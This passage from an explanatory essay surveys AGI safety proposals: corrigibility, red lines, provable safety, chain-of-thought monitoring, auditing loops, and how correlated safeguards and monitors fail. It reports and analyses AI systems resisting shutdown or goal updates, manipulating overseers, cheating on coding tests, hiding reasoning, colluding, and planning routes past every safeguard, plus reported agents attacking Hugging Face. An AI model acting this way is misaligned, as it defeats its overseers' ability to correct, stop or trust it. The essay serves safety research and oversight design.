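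Holtman tested the idea in a simulated car factory. The agent starts with a goal that values petrol cars twice as highly as electric ones. After its sixth step, people decide they no longer want petrol cars and update the goal. At each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and use the remaining resources to lobby for delaying the update. Without the correction, an agent with enough lobbying power delayed the update for the whole 25-step run. With the correction, it never lobbied, however effective lobbying would have been. The correction keeps people in control, but it does not protect them from their own decisions. If they later asked for petrol cars again, the agent would obey, even if that made global warming worse.

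Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, reached a similar result. The agent chooses its actions by planning in an imaginary world where the stop button has no effect, then carries out those actions in the real world. It therefore has no direct reason to protect itself from the button, but it may have an indirect one. An agent told to make paperclips might find that it could make more by threatening people, and that threats work better if nobody can reach the button. Holtman added two other safeguards, a time limit and an automatic stop if the agent becomes too powerful, but concluded that no known technique brings the remaining risk to zero. Any powerful agent would need several redundant safety mechanisms and layers of oversight.

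The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed agents that have no preference about *when* they shut down. Such an agent might prefer making five paperclips before noon to making three before noon, but have no preference between either of those and making ten before midnight. It therefore wouldn't use resources to move its shutdown from noon to midnight or the reverse. This would remove a motive for resisting shutdown without requiring the agent to share its developers' values. But the agent could still do harm before shutdown, and developers would still have to train a capable system to lack this preference and check that it stays that way.

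*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the single utility function with five, ranked so that safety outweighs the task. The first four reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth and avoiding irreversible effects, and the fifth rewards doing the task well. Nayebi proved that in a one-round game, the best strategy for such an agent meets all of Soares and colleagues' demands except the one about building other agents, which does not arise in a single round. If the agent learns the five functions with small errors, the probability of a violation stays small.

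Nayebi extended the result to many rounds and to agents that create other agents, but only by assuming that the safety margins are larger than anything the agent could gain in later rounds. This assumption can hold only if the agent gives the next round less than a ninth of the weight it gives the current one. An AGI managing a months-long project would have to give later rounds much more weight than that.

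### What correction makes possible

Nayebi also proved that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. In the one-round game, an agent can accept correction and still do more harm than good on average, and a beneficial agent can resist correction. Getting from corrigibility to benefit takes two more assumptions. The overseer must be *vigilant*, pressing the button whenever the agent's plan looks worse than stopping, and stopping must not itself be harmful on average. With Nayebi's five utility functions, these assumptions ensure that the agent does no net harm on average.

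The overseer therefore has to notice the problem through monitoring, testing and human review. Corrigibility makes those layers more useful, so counting only the emergencies that an off switch stops would greatly understate its value. Suppose a system starts with five serious flaws, and each round of review finds half of those that remain. If the developers can repair what they find, about 0.16 flaws remain on average after five rounds. If the system resists all repairs after the first round, an average of 2.5 remain, however good the reviewers are.

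The calculation assumes that people survive each flaw long enough to repair it, and Holtman's 2020 paper warns that they may not. The repairs can also go wrong. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) points out that a system that learns from people's amendments has an incentive to manipulate them into removing restrictions. The paper suggests an emergency stop as an extra layer, to halt such a system if it starts to diverge catastrophically from human values.

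Some researchers hope to get corrigibility as a by-product of good values. In the talk *AI*, Russell (2024) described machines that try to satisfy human preferences while uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine would accept being switched off, because the attempt is evidence that it is doing something people don't want. But in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gave examples in which a programmer's error in the machine's model of human preferences removes this incentive. The same error could make correction necessary and make the machine refuse it, so Carey argued for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions.

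Soares and colleagues had a more general worry about safeguards that restrain a system with bad incentives. If developers penalise deception, for instance, a capable system may look for ways to mislead them that fall outside the definition of deception. Soares and colleagues compared such safeguards to a cooling element added to a toaster that burns bread. They wanted a system that never looks for a way round its safeguards. Holtman, whose approach comes from safety engineering, expected that some incentives to do so would remain and wanted several independent layers to contain them. These aims are compatible, but they lead to different judgements about a system that seems safe only because its safeguards are holding. Holtman could accept it if enough layers were in place, while Soares and colleagues would say that the developers had already made a mistake.

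### Red lines

Accepting shutdown does not limit what a system does before someone shuts it down. In the same talk, Russell proposed that governments set *red lines*, a short list of things AI systems must never do, and require developers to prove that their systems won't do them. His examples include copying themselves without permission, breaking into other computer systems and advising terrorists on how to build biological weapons. He would also require a detector that nobody can remove and an off switch as a backup.

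Russell chose red lines because he thinks "safe" is too general a property to define. People draw the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour differently across cultures and situations, but some behaviour is clearly unsafe. Ideally, each line would be clear enough for a machine to detect violations. The lines would also have to be easy to defend in public, because Russell expects AI companies to lobby hard against them.

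His examples are close to necessary, because it is hard to describe an acceptable AGI that breaks into computers without authorisation. But a system could obey every line and still manipulate people, give dangerously bad medical advice or run a power grid badly. More lines would cover more of these harms, but the new ones would probably be harder to define. Even some of the original examples depend on context, because the same question about viruses could come from a terrorist or a vaccine researcher, and the system may be unable to distinguish them.

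Companies object that they cannot say with high confidence how their systems will behave. Russell replied that this results from the technology they chose, and compared them to an imaginary aviation industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers. A regulator would refuse to certify birds that eat passengers or drop them in the sea, even if birds are difficult to control.

Russell's logic is sound, although the comparison is a little unfair to systems that haven't yet hurt anyone. A safe system must respect the red lines, so if a developer can justify only 95% confidence that a system won't break into other computers, it cannot justify more than 95% confidence that the system is safe. That leaves a serious gap in the case for releasing the system, even if the developer has no evidence that it is worse than its rivals. OpenAI's agents did cross this line in 2026, when they attacked Hugging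 Face.

The quality of the evidence that a system meets a condition matters as much as the choice of condition. The outside reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* doubted that behavioural tests alone could provide the assurance needed for a deployment where failure would be very serious. They also wanted a model of the system and its surroundings, and evidence about the organisation running it.

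Red lines can help other safeguards even though they cover few harms directly. A detector is easier to build for a precise rule than for "dangerous behaviour", and an operator who sees a clear violation has less reason to hesitate to use the off switch. The switch depends on the rule against copying, because stopping one copy of an AGI achieves little if others are running on computers its operators don't control. If a catastrophe can happen only after the system has copied itself, proof that the system will never copy itself also rules out that catastrophe.

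### Proof against a formal specification

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed building every powerful AI system from *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a written specification. Computers would run only software with such a proof.

Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, an AI system first finds a good way to do a task. People write a specification with help from AI. An AI system then writes a program for the task and a proof that the program meets the specification, and a separate checker verifies the proof. They did not expect the program to be a neural network, because the inner workings of today's language models seem far too messy to verify. They hoped AI tools could extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

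The plan does not require trusting the AI that writes the proof, because even a hostile AGI could not get a false proof past a correct checker. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy, and one proof checker they mention is only 300 lines long. A component that small might be free of faults, like the "possibly perfect" channel that Littlewood and Rushby described.

Tegmark and Omohundro would apply the same idea outside the AI system. A terrorist who wanted to release an engineered virus might need an AI to design it, a data centre to run the AI, a machine to make the DNA and drones to spread the virus. If each of these would not run without a proof of safety, the attack would have to get past several barriers. But a mistake shared by all the specifications would weaken every barrier at once.

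Proof isn't strictly necessary for safety, because a system can be safe without anyone having proved it. Tegmark and Omohundro accepted this but argued that, without a proof, a hostile AGI would probably find a flaw and exploit it. Part of their argument is that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. That is correct, but a proof may exist that nobody has found. Their argument therefore shows why proof would be valuable, but it doesn't show that every unproved system is unsafe.

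The harm that remains after a successful proof depends on what the developers proved. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a broader research programme with three parts:

- a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which provides a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

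A flaw in the world model or the specification can make a valid proof useless. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is easy to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. They also repeat a well-known story that the code preventing an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years. A system protected by that code could satisfy their specification, because anyone who typed eight zeros would have valid credentials. A requirement not to drive humanity extinct is far harder to specify than a login rule.

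World models are difficult for a different reason. A proof about a program can be exact, but a proof that a drone will not hurt anyone also depends on its motors, the weather and the people below. Tegmark and Omohundro list several related problems as unsolved, including how to limit the errors in models of physical hardware and how to build sensors that an attacker cannot fool.

Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative" because they doubt that anyone can yet understand machine learning well enough to rule out faults. They also expect an AGI to represent the world in ways that may not match human concepts. People would write the safety requirements in human terms, so someone would have to show that those terms still describe what the AGI is doing. A proof checker cannot show this, because it checks only whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

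Nayebi shows that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan is compatible with this result because their hardware would run only systems that come with a proof, but the result means the hardware must reject some safe systems along with the unsafe ones. Nayebi doubts that people would accept such a restriction and suggests checking behaviour over a limited number of steps, which a computer can do efficiently. That check does not cover what the agent does after the last step.

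AI has become much better at finding proofs since 2023. In 2024, for example, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof produced machine-checked solutions to three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and later systems have gone further. This progress makes one of the hardest parts of the plan look more achievable than it did when Bloomfield and Rushby first raised their doubts. It does much less to answer their objection about world models, because Olympiad problems are precise and no one has to check the answers against the physical world.

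For now, proof may be most promising in the other layers. Developers could try to prove that a monitor receives every action the system takes, or that nobody can disable the off switch through software. These claims are small and precise, and proving them would be useful even if nobody ever proved a whole AGI safe.

### Readable reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A person or another AI system can read this text, called a *chain of thought*, for signs that the model is planning something harmful. In July 2025, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and several dozen other researchers from AI companies, universities and government institutes published a paper calling such monitoring a new but fragile opportunity for safety.

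The strength of their proposal comes from an argument about how these models work. A language model can do only a limited number of calculation steps in a row before it produces the next piece of text. If a task needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person uses paper for long multiplication. So on sufficiently hard tasks, part of the reasoning must pass through the text.

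If a serious harm requires so much reasoning that the model must write it down, then written reasoning is a necessary condition of the harm. This makes it much more useful than a feature that safe systems happen to have, because a monitor would get a chance to catch every such plan before the model carried it out. The monitor would still miss some harmful acts that need little planning. The text may also leave out things that influenced the model, so a harmless-looking chain of thought doesn't show that the model is safe.

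Readable reasoning isn't strictly necessary for safety, since a well-designed AGI might be safe even if nobody can follow its reasoning. But monitors that read the reasoning depend on it, as do investigators who want to know why a system misbehaved. Like other monitors, these also depend on the ability to stop the system.

The argument from hard tasks can weaken as models become more capable, because "hard" is relative to the model. Suppose 90% of dangerous plans require written reasoning and a monitor catches 80% of those. It then misses 28% of all dangerous plans. If a more capable model needs written reasoning for only half of them, the monitor misses 60%, even though it still catches 80% of the plans that require written reasoning. A model designed to carry out long calculations internally could avoid the need for text altogether.

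In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had become less monitorable. That doesn't refute the argument that hard tasks require written reasoning, since a model may still need the text even when monitors learn less from it. But it confirms that the paper was right to call the opportunity fragile, and it means that developers cannot take a monitor's detection rate on one model and assume that it holds for the next. Korbak, Balesni and their co-authors recommended that developers measure how well monitors can follow each model's reasoning and take the result into account when deciding how to train and deploy it. A safety case that gives credit to such a monitor should state the lowest acceptable score and what the developer will do if a new model falls below it. (Training a model against its monitor raises separate problems.)

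Bloomfield and Rushby mention chains of thought only briefly, as something developers might adapt to support outside checks on a model. They are reluctant to trust AI components, so they would probably give little weight to a model's account of its own reasoning without other evidence.

### Legg's three requirements

Each proposal so far covers part of the problem. In a five-minute talk in December 2023, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, tried to list everything an AGI would need to act ethically. He said that any plan for AGI safety must give the system a good model of the world, good reasoning, and a specification of the values and ethics it should follow.

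Legg proposed building these into a repeated process of deliberation. The system would consider its possible actions, predict their effects with its world model, reason about how well each fits the specified ethics, and choose the best fit. He expected future foundation models (large models trained for general use) to have world models and reasoning as good as a person's. He also thought specifying the ethics was manageable, as long as people wanted fairly normal human values. He invited anyone who thought this was a terrible idea to tell him why.

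Each of the three requirements is necessary for a system that has to make ethical decisions by itself. For example, an AGI with excellent values might still cause a disaster if it misunderstood the effects of its actions. None of the three is necessary for every safe machine, since a thermostat can be safe with no ethics and hardly any model of the world.

The requirements differ greatly in how useful they are as safety checks. Nearly any AGI would have a good world model and good reasoning, because it could not match people across most cognitive tasks without them. Testing for them would therefore screen out very few unsafe systems, and both abilities may make a system with bad aims more dangerous. Most of the evidence for safety would have to come from the third requirement.

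A good specification is not enough either, because the system also has to act on it. A person can give excellent answers in an ethics exam and still steal. Legg's deliberation process is meant to make the ethical judgement determine the action. His list therefore implies a fourth requirement, that the process actually controls what the system does, even when acting ethically conflicts with something else the system has learned to pursue. Developers would have to show this separately. If they could, the list would come much closer to being sufficient than any of the other proposals.

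Bloomfield and Rushby's discussion of ethical rules suggests that "fairly normal human values" would still leave a lot undecided. They cite research that finds five basic moral principles across societies, including care, fairness and loyalty, but people weigh them differently. Suppose a self-driving car must either hit a vehicle that has run a red light or swerve onto a pavement full of pedestrians. Fairness might mean treating all lives equally, or it might mean sparing the pedestrians because they never agreed to the risks of car travel. Care might give the car a special duty to its own passengers.

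A system can also apply the right values to a mistaken picture of the situation. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a language model asked to rewrite a text. It may be helping a person write in a second language or helping a student plagiarise, and it often has no way to tell which. A better world model would not necessarily solve this, because the system may not receive the information it needs. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that general ethical rules cannot currently assure the safety of general-purpose AI, although people could use them to build controls for particular applications.

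Legg's requirements also apply to one system at a time. Even if one developer met all of them, a criminal or a hostile government might use another AGI that met only the first two. Protection against that would have to come from outside the well-behaved system, for example from secure computer networks and controls on who can order dangerous DNA.

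## Do the layers proposed for AGI fail independently?

No single proposal makes an AGI safe, so the leading developers plan to combine several. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to try to train an aligned model, and the second is to surround the model with monitoring and access controls that could limit the harm if the training failed. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) lists defence in depth among its core principles.

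According to Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, many alignment researchers used to look for one extremely dependable technique, but more now expect every technique to have *failure modes*, circumstances in which it has a real chance of failing. As with other protective layers, combining techniques helps only if they don't all fail on the same occasions.

### Catching misalignment when prevention fails

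Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argued in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) that detecting bad behaviour matters more than preventing it. Samuel Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, based a whole plan on a similar idea in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025). In bowling, bumpers block the gutters so that a beginner's badly aimed ball still reaches the pins. Bowman doubts that developers will learn how to align an AGI reliably in time, but thinks they can catch their failures and correct them. They would work in a loop:

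1. Fine-tune a model to be helpful, harmless and honest.
2. Audit it several times along the way, using many methods in parallel.
3. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, look for the cause in the training data, the logs and earlier versions of the model.
4. Rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary, change whatever seems to have caused the problem, and train again.
5. When the audits no longer find anything, release the model gradually and monitor it. If warning signs appear, go back to step 3.

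Anthropic had already completed a small version of this loop. It tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, found the model cheating on coding tasks, and partly fixed this by changing the fine-tuning.

The audits would include trying to provoke bad behaviour, examining the model's internal workings, and using prompts outside the usual conversation format. Bowman doesn't expect any one method to be reliable enough, but he thinks that roughly half a dozen, each built to a high standard, should detect potentially catastrophic misalignment in any plausible early AGI. To evade them all, a system would have to plan harm without leaving any hint of it in its internal representations or written reasoning. It would also have to tell real opportunities to cause harm from many artificial ones, while people spot-checked its work.

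The half-dozen figure is a judgement, and it depends heavily on how much the audits overlap. If six audits each missed half of all misaligned systems, independently, only one misaligned system in 64 would pass all six. If the audits overlapped so much that they were only as effective as two independent ones, one in four would pass. Bowman recommends testing the audits together by having a red team that knows all of them try to build a misaligned model that passes. If the team succeeds, the developer has found a weakness, but failure is only weak evidence of safety because there are so many other ways for a model to be misaligned.

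Bowman also observed that developers had seen essentially no natural case of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. That is encouraging, although nobody would have recorded a case that every test missed. Some of the audits also rely on reading the model's reasoning, and OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable.

The plan is for early AGI, which Bowman describes as roughly matching human experts in at least some key areas. He expects it to start failing when systems become substantially superhuman at reasoning. Existing training methods may then stop producing aligned models, so the loop might never end. A system that is much better than people at reasoning about AI safety might also find ways round the audits that no human tester would think of, so a model that passed them could still be misaligned. Bowman hopes that early AGIs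 will by then be doing much of the safety research. (He also worries that repeating the loop could select for models that evade the audits.)

### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Bowman wants safeguards that are largely independent, but he doesn't work out which ones are. Dung and Mai tried to do this for seven techniques that aim to make a model safe through its training or design:

- *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF): people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer.
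- *Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF): an AI does the rating, following principles that people have written.
- *Weak-to-strong generalisation*: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.
- *Debate*: two AIs argue opposite sides of a question, and training rewards the one that persuades a human judge.
- *Representation engineering*: researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.
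- *Scientist AI*: developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- *Iterated amplification*: a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, then uses the results to train a stronger AI.

They then considered seven conditions that might make these techniques fail. Developers might reject a technique because of its *safety tax*, the money or performance they would lose by using it. AI capabilities might become extreme or jump suddenly. A model might learn early in training to pretend to be aligned, or several AIs might collude against their overseers. Training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, might make a model misbehave much more widely, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Judging an answer might be no easier than producing it. Finally, a model might generalise from its alignment training in dangerous ways in new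 situations.

Dung and Mai's verdicts are below, with "yes" where a condition could defeat the technique:

| Technique | Safety tax | Extreme or sudden capability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging is hard | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
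| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

RLHF fails at very high capability because people cannot accurately rate answers far beyond their own knowledge. It avoids collusion because all the feedback comes from people. RLAIF might cope with harder tasks, but the AI rater could collude with the model it rates. Dung and Mai also knew of no demonstration that RLAIF works when the rater is much weaker than the model, so a sudden jump in capability could defeat it. Weak-to-strong generalisation has a similar problem if each generation of models has to supervise the next.

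Researchers designed debate for systems more capable than people, but a human judge might eventually be unable to follow the arguments. Debate could deal with early deception because, in theory, an honest debater can expose a dishonest one. Representation engineering does not need anyone to judge answers, but a model that has already learned to deceive might trick the researchers, and training it on its internal patterns might teach it to deceive more effectively.

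Scientist AI has the fewest definite weaknesses because a system without goals has no motive to deceive anyone. For the foreseeable future, though, it would probably be much less capable than ordinary models, so developers would have strong reasons to build something else. Iterated amplification is expensive because a person has to split up every task.

The three cheap techniques, RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation, have nearly the same weaknesses. All three adjust a model that has already acquired most of its abilities, and all three need feedback from something that can tell good answers from bad ones. Five of the seven conditions could therefore make all three fail at once. Adding representation engineering leaves only two conditions that could make every technique fail, early deception and dangerous generalisation. Adding debate as well leaves only dangerous generalisation,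 so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering.

Combining these techniques may not be possible. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its alignment together, whereas companies currently teach most of the abilities first. Scientist AI would need an entirely different kind of training. Companies also have the least reason to fund the techniques with the most distinctive weaknesses, so Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might pursue them.

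### How far to trust the table

Dung and Mai's text doesn't always match their table. In the table, iterated amplification is not prone to early deception or collusion, but according to the text it may be prone to both. Dangerous generalisation is a key weakness of representation engineering in both the table and the text, but a later passage omits it. For Scientist AI, extreme capability is a failure mode in the text but is marked as unclear in the table. These discrepancies don't affect the result for the three cheap techniques.

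A "yes" in the table means only that a technique has a real chance of failing, so two techniques with the same "yes" won't necessarily fail together. As with Eckhardt and Lee's programs, which tend to fail on the same demands, adding a second technique may still help, but less than you would expect from multiplying the failure rates.

The table can also make techniques look more independent than they are, because one condition can cause another. For example, a sudden jump in capability could make a model better at deception and make its answers harder to judge. Two techniques could then fail together even if no column has a "yes" for both.

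Some experimental evidence suggests that the layers can fail together. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained language models to behave badly in response to a hidden trigger and then tried to remove the behaviour. RLHF, fine-tuning on good examples and adversarial training were not enough to remove it, even when combined.

Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it highly exploratory. They left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which they consider promising additions because these work so differently from the techniques they analysed. Their results therefore apply to Google DeepMind's first line of defence, training, but have little bearing on its second or on most of Bowman's audits. The version they published in conference proceedings in July 2026 has the same verdicts and inconsistencies.

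Foom, a science journalism website, reported that the study showed companies' conventional safety methods all tend to fail at once in certain foreseeable situations. That claim is too strong, because the analysis did not cover monitoring. Dung told the site, more modestly, that few people had thought systematically about what defence in depth means for AI, which seems fair.

### Measuring the overlap between AI monitors

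A few researchers have measured how often AI-based checks make the same mistakes. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied gates that decide whether an AI agent may carry out a proposed action, such as deleting a database. The correct response to 560 of the 1,119 test actions was to block them. Yang compared four language-model judges with a layer of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text.

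Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked. If their misses had been independent, they would have shared about six, but they shared 29. The rule layer missed 13.4% and shared only seven misses with one of those judges, compared with about eight expected if their misses were independent.

Yang converts these results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

equivalent layers = log(joint miss rate) / log(typical miss rate)

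The typical miss rate is the geometric mean of the individual rates. Two layers that fail independently score 2. If requests for human review count as misses, the pairs of judges scored between 1.2 and 1.4, and all four judges together scored 1.65. The rule layer and one judge scored between 1.9 and 2.1, which makes them equivalent to more independent layers than all four judges together.

A layer's accuracy alone was a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A cruder list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the actions it should have blocked, yet for each group of judges, it caught two or three actions the group had missed.

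However, the rule layer has serious limits. It missed 53% of what it should have blocked in one set of actions from areas its rules did not cover. On another team's test set, where every layer missed most of the cases, its mistakes were only about midway between fully shared with the judges and independent of them. The combined data showed no detectable overlap, but the rule layer did not pass the formal test of independence that Yang had planned in advance, so its independence remains unproven. Yang also could not establish why the judges' mistakes overlap. Hard cases accounted for between 32% and 62% of the excess overlap, depending on the method of calculation, and the rest may or may not come from shared blind spots.

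Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied judges that choose the better of two answers. They combined five freely available models with two styles of prompt to make ten judges, and tested them on 1,133 pairs of answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors, written ρ, was 0.21. Hossain and colleagues used a standard formula to find how many independent judges would provide as much statistical information as n correlated ones:

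effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The ten judges were worth about 3.5. (This is a different measure from Yang's, so the two results aren't directly comparable.)

Better models also made correlated errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. But the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

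Using models from different companies may therefore not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors if they come from the same developer or use the same underlying architecture. But among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). Yang likewise found no clear advantage in using judges from different companies. Using a different kind of AI may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a specialised grading model and found that the language models also made nearly all of the grading model's confident errors.

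Mixing strong and weak models increased independence more. The correlation between a leading model's errors and those of a freely available one averaged only 0.07, and adding five freely available judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet a majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. A developer should therefore consider how often the whole group fails as well as how independent its members are.

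These results are relevant to AI monitors, but they don't measure how often monitors would miss the same act of sabotage. Hossain and colleagues' judges compared answers, and people and language models wrote the actions in Yang's study as test cases.

### Audits with a shared investigator

The closest evidence on Bowman's audits comes from Sheshadri and colleagues, who planted hidden behaviours in language models and tried to find them with different tools. They did not report how often two tools missed the same model, but some individual results are encouraging for layering. One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. An investigator using ordinary chat rarely discovered it, and tools that look inside the model did not help. But with a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the investigator found it in 15 of 16 runs on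 one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

The tools helped much less on the models that were hardest to audit, where nine of the twelve did worse than ordinary chat. The way Sheshadri and colleagues trained these models was therefore a common cause of failure for very different tools.

The tools also shared an investigator, a language model that had to interpret their findings. In one case, a tool that examines the model's internals found features related to the format of programming problems. The hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests, but the investigator did not make the connection. In another, summaries of conversations described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic, which was exactly the behaviour it was hiding, but the investigator mistook this for flattery. Audits that report to the same AI or the same employee share a component that a list of the audits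 would not show.

### A system that looks for the gap

Random faults seldom get past several layers, but a system that is trying to get past them can search for a way. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) compares AGI safety with computer security, where a flaw that ordinary users would almost never trigger is still dangerous because an attacker searches for it. If a misaligned AGI is capable enough to find a path through every safeguard, the layers do not fail independently, because its capability is a common cause of their failures.

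Seven harmful actions in Yang's test set got past both the judge and the rules. If harmful actions arrived at random from that set, about one in 80 would get past both, but a system that knew which seven would get through could succeed every time. A third layer that stopped six of the seven would cut the random risk by 86%, but it would make no difference to a system that could find the remaining one. Yang therefore warns against relying on the measured independence if an attacker adapts to the safeguards.

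*SAGE* (2026), a proposal for layered controls on generative AI, includes a formula that applies here. Let γ be the probability of some event that could defeat every layer at once. If the layers fail independently whenever that event does not occur, then

probability that all fail ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × (product of the layers' miss rates)

Suppose there is a 1% chance (γ) that a system is both misaligned and capable enough to get past every layer, and that otherwise six layers each miss independently one time in four. The limit on the risk is then about 1.02%. A seventh layer lowers it only to 1.01%, whereas halving γ lowers it to 0.52%. More layers can't bring the limit below γ, just as repeated checks can't catch the hidden fifth of unsafe systems.

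There is little direct evidence on how safeguards fail against an adaptive attacker. Yang cites an earlier study in which an adaptive attacker faced a seven-layer defence against *jailbreaks* (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions). Correlations between the layers' failures ranged from 0.30 to 0.75. But every layer depended on the same model, so the study cannot show how much of the correlation was due to the attacker.

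### Can the layers hold against it?

Bowman replies that early AGI won't be capable enough to find a path through all the safeguards. This is reasonable up to a point, because searching for a gap risks detection. If a system needed 30 attempts to find one, and each attempt had a 20% chance of alerting its overseers, it would have about one chance in 800 of finishing the search unnoticed. Safeguards that would eventually fail can still expose the system while it searches, provided that people respond to the first alarm.

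That calculation assumes that the system has to search for a way past the checks. If it already knows how they work, it may plan a way past them without triggering any. Developers could keep some checks secret, but this would be difficult because researchers publish much of their work on auditing, and future models may learn about it in training. Bowman also wants early AGIs to automate safety research, which would mean giving them detailed knowledge of the safeguards they have to pass. A leak could weaken many audits at once, so relying on secrecy is itself a possible common cause of failure. Giving a red team full knowledge of the audits is a sensible precaution because it tests how well they would work without secrecy.

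The most convincing reply is to add layers that do not depend on the system's cooperation. Researchers in *AI control* try to design safeguards that would prevent severe harm even if the model were misaligned. Access limits and power cut-offs work the same way whatever the agent's goals are, whereas an audit of the agent's reasoning may work only if the agent does not hide that reasoning. Yang's rule layer may owe some of its independence to a similar difference in kind, since it does not use a language model.

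But these layers restrict only the routes their designers thought of. People also have to maintain them, and a capable system might persuade those people to grant exceptions. If the system helps write the software that the safeguards run on, the safeguards are no longer independent of it. Developers cannot assume that separate copies of a system will fail separately. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

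Bowman and his critics agree that layers of this kind may fail against a system far more capable than people, but they disagree about whether developers will know when they are close to building one. Bowman expects capability tests, red teams and warning signs in earlier models to provide substantial evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that safeguards can work on every weaker system and still fail on the first one able to defeat them, and that nobody may get a chance to correct the mistake. Bowman's loop works only if developers survive each failure they have to learn from, so they would have to stop before building such a system or already have safeguards that do not depend on outwitting it.

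## Does a check keep its value once developers select or train on it?

In Bowman's loop, the developer retrains a model that fails an audit and audits it again until it passes. A developer could instead test a system once and reject it if it fails, or reward the system during training for passing the check. The check and the result may be identical in all three cases, but a pass is worth much less if the developer trained the system to produce it.

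### Retraining until a system passes

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, MacDermott (2025) imagines a developer with a list of ideas for training an aligned AI, nine in ten of which produce a misaligned model. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. If a model fails, the developer discards it and trains another using an idea picked at random from the list.

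Of every 100 models trained this way, 10 are aligned, and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those pass too. The first model to pass therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, compared with 10% for an untested model. The number of earlier failures doesn't change that chance if each attempt is independent and the developer knows both the prior probability of safety, s, and the false-pass rate, q.

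Developers don't know s, however, and a run of failures suggests that it is low. Suppose that every safe system passes and that q is 0.1. By Bayes' rule, a pass gives a 0.91 probability of safety if s is 0.5, but only 0.34 if s is 0.05. A developer who starts out thinking that these two values of s are equally likely should lose confidence as the failures accumulate:

| Failures before the first pass | Probability that the passing system is safe |
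|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.35 |

The check is as good at the end as it was at the beginning. What has changed is the developer's estimate of how often the training works. (If q is uncertain as well, the failures are also some evidence that the check is strict, which offsets part of the loss.)

A comment on *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that real attempts will have much in common. The same community comes up with most of the ideas, and the problem may be harder than all of its members think, so every recorded failure should lower their estimate of s. Another reader of MacDermott's post makes a similar objection, and the response is that testing still helps as long as some ideas work and others don't. That seems right, but the developer still doesn't know whether this condition holds.

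MacDermott also concedes that the numbers could be much worse. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned.

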